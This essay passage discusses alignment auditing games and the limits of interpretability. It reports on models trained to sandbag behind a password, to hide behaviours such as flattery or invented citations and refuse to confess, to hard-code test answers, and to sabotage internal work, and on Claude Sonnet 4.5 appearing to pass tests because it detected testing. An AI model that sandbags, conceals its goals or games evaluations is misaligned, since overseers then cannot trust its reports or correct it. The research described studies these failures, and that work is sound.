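Auditors did badly in a harder game run by Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute. A red team trained two of five models to sandbag, meaning to conceal how capable they were, by doing worse on certain tests unless the question contained a password. It also gave some of the harmless models strange habits to confuse the auditors, a blue team of three or four people. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try out prompts and apply probes. It judged one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models, and it judged two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would give two and a half correct on average.

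The blue team's probes correctly pointed to one of the sandbaggers, but they also raised false alarms, and their results were hard to read and check. Nobody knew how far to trust the probes, so the team as a group could not use their evidence to reach a correct judgement.

Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correctly answered test question restored both sandbaggers to full performance. But the same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. People could therefore remove the hidden behaviour without knowing which models had it, and for some purposes this kind of control is enough, even without much understanding.

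AI systems can also act as auditors. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that an AI agent solved the game devised by Marks and colleagues in 13 per cent of attempts. It often failed because it settled too early on a wrong idea. Running many agents and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent. If agents succeeded independently of one another, the chance that at least one would find the answer would be 43 per cent with four agents and 75 per cent with ten. Either the agents tended to make the same mistakes or the pooling process sometimes failed to select the right answer, and both problems also occur in human groups.

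AuditBench is a broader test. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to confess. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, which could write up to 25,000 tokens per investigation and then submit ten guesses. An investigation counted as successful if any guess was right.

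The most successful tool, with a success rate of 58.0 per cent, had another AI system write many different openings for a text and let the model under study continue them, without looking inside the model. The interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on those with the stronger training against confessing. Anthropic's goal for 2027 therefore still looked distant in February 2026. The test may understate what is possible, since a more capable investigator might use the tools better, and the tools did not include natural language autoencoders.

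The investigator often failed because it didn't interpret the evidence correctly. One model had learned to write programs that appeared to solve impossible problems by building in the answers to the test cases. A sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding. But in another case, features about government and AI regulation led it to ask a model about AI policy, and it found the model's bias against regulation in eight of 16 runs, compared with one of 16 without the tool.

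Auditing games give some evidence that a group can learn something important about a model while understanding only a little of it, as three of the four teams did in 2025. They also suggest that more findings will not help unless somebody can work out what they mean when combined. Woodside and Hendrycks raised this difficulty about composition, though here it arose with one hidden habit rather than a whole mind.

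Success in such games is weak evidence about a superintelligence, for several reasons. Training that adds one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of a network, so a planted goal may be easier to find than one that developed gradually. People also chose all the behaviours, so each has a description people can understand. The models have been trained to keep a secret, but they do not study their auditors and change tactics. Auditors of a real system would also not know whether there was anything to find. In *Who’s the Evil Twin?* (2025), the auditors knew that one model in a pair misbehaved and had to identify it, and they relied on hints about what the bad behaviour was.

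Some auditing games are deliberately easy. Anthropic tried a light version of its own pre-release audit on five models, three of which sabotaged work inside the company but made no effort to avoid detection. One human auditor, helped by an AI agent, had to identify those three. Such a game can show that an audit fails in basic cases, but passing it would be no evidence that the audit can catch a system that hides its sabotage.

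Researchers could make the games more like the real problem by handicapping the auditors. The DeepMind team suggests forbidding auditors to read the model's outputs and having them pass the outputs to a weaker model instead. This would imitate a future in which people could no longer judge a system's answers for themselves, though it would not make the model better at hiding things.

### Reasoning from the extreme case

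Woodside and Hendrycks themselves raise an objection to the argument about superintelligence. In another post from their 2022 series, they warn against dismissing safety research because it might not work on an imagined system of unlimited ability. They point out that nobody knows what a superintelligence will look like, so researchers who start from one get hardly any feedback on whether they are making progress. These researchers may also overlook measures that developers would have to build in before such a system existed. Woodside and Hendrycks prefer to ask whether a piece of research improves the present situation.

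They think small improvements in reliability are very valuable. Suppose a system has a 0.1 per cent chance of a disastrous failure each day. Its chance of getting through ten years without one is less than 3 per cent. If better tools reduce the daily risk to 0.01 per cent, its chance of getting through ten years rises to about 69 per cent. Someone who asked only whether the tools made the system perfectly safe would miss this difference.

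If critics use the argument that people could not understand a superintelligence against research on current models, they are reasoning from the extreme case in this same way. The argument also assumes that the tools stay fixed while the system improves. Woodside and Hendrycks say that what matters is the relative strength of a system and its safeguards, and AI interpreters may improve along with the models they describe. But the human reader at the end of the process would not improve, so what people themselves can grasp would still be limited.

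The two posts don't strictly contradict each other, since Woodside and Hendrycks did not endorse every criticism they listed and accept that imagining a superintelligence can be useful. A warning about how to spend research effort also can't show that the argument's premises are false. A company that intends to use interpretability to certify a superintelligence before releasing it needs an answer to the argument, because the extreme case is the one it would face. But the argument gives a company little reason to stop using interpretability to find faults in next year's model.

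### Whether to build such systems

In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI* (2021), Yampolskiy argues that if people can neither understand nor predict superintelligent agents, they will be "completely at the mercy of those agents". The interviewer, Lucas Perry, replies that adults give children simplified explanations and can still look after them well. Yampolskiy accepts this but says that anyone who relies on such a system for advice has surrendered control to it. The comparison also leaves out the teachers, doctors and relatives who can notice when a parent is harming a child. People would have no such protection from a superintelligence unless other systems of similar ability monitored it, and people would then have to trust those systems.

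Anyone who finds that situation unacceptable will naturally conclude that nobody should build such systems. The case for waiting can stand even if people might eventually understand them, as the more hopeful view of Yudkowsky and Soares shows. It is enough that people don't understand them yet and could not undo a serious mistake.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that interpretability is neither sufficient nor necessary for alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend). Societies already use specifications, regulations and contracts to control companies and complicated software that they don't fully understand. Barak suspects that the algorithms inside AI models are inherently messy, so a description that is right in 99.999 per cent of cases would be too complicated to read, and a readable one would be wrong too often. For safety,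 he would choose reliability over interpretability.

Barak argues persuasively that understanding is not sufficient, since somebody could understand exactly why a system was dangerous and still be unable to change it. His claim that understanding is not necessary is more doubtful. Inspectors can hold a company to a rule because they can usually find out whether it has broken the rule, and because its managers are people whose motives they understand. The tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 show how a system can appear to meet a specification because it has detected that it is being tested. Researchers may need to examine some of its reasoning or internal states to find out whether the tests are valid, even if nobody needs a full explanation.

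Barak doesn't want interpretability research to stop. He thinks it could help as a diagnostic, for example by showing which of two training methods leads to more deception. A tool can be wrong fairly often and still be useful for this comparison, as long as it is wrong equally often for both methods.

The case for partial tools is strongest while AI systems remain near human level, because people can often check what a tool suggests. The DeepMind team could test its explanation of Gemini's behaviour by changing one instruction, and Taylor and colleagues could tell their blue team how many models it had misjudged. People will be able to make fewer of these checks as systems move further beyond human ability, so they have good reason to find out now which tools give false alarms and which miss real problems. Amodei wants to use the time available to improve the tools, and hopes that democracies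 can gain a lead of a year or two in AI and devote part of it to interpretability before they build the most powerful systems.
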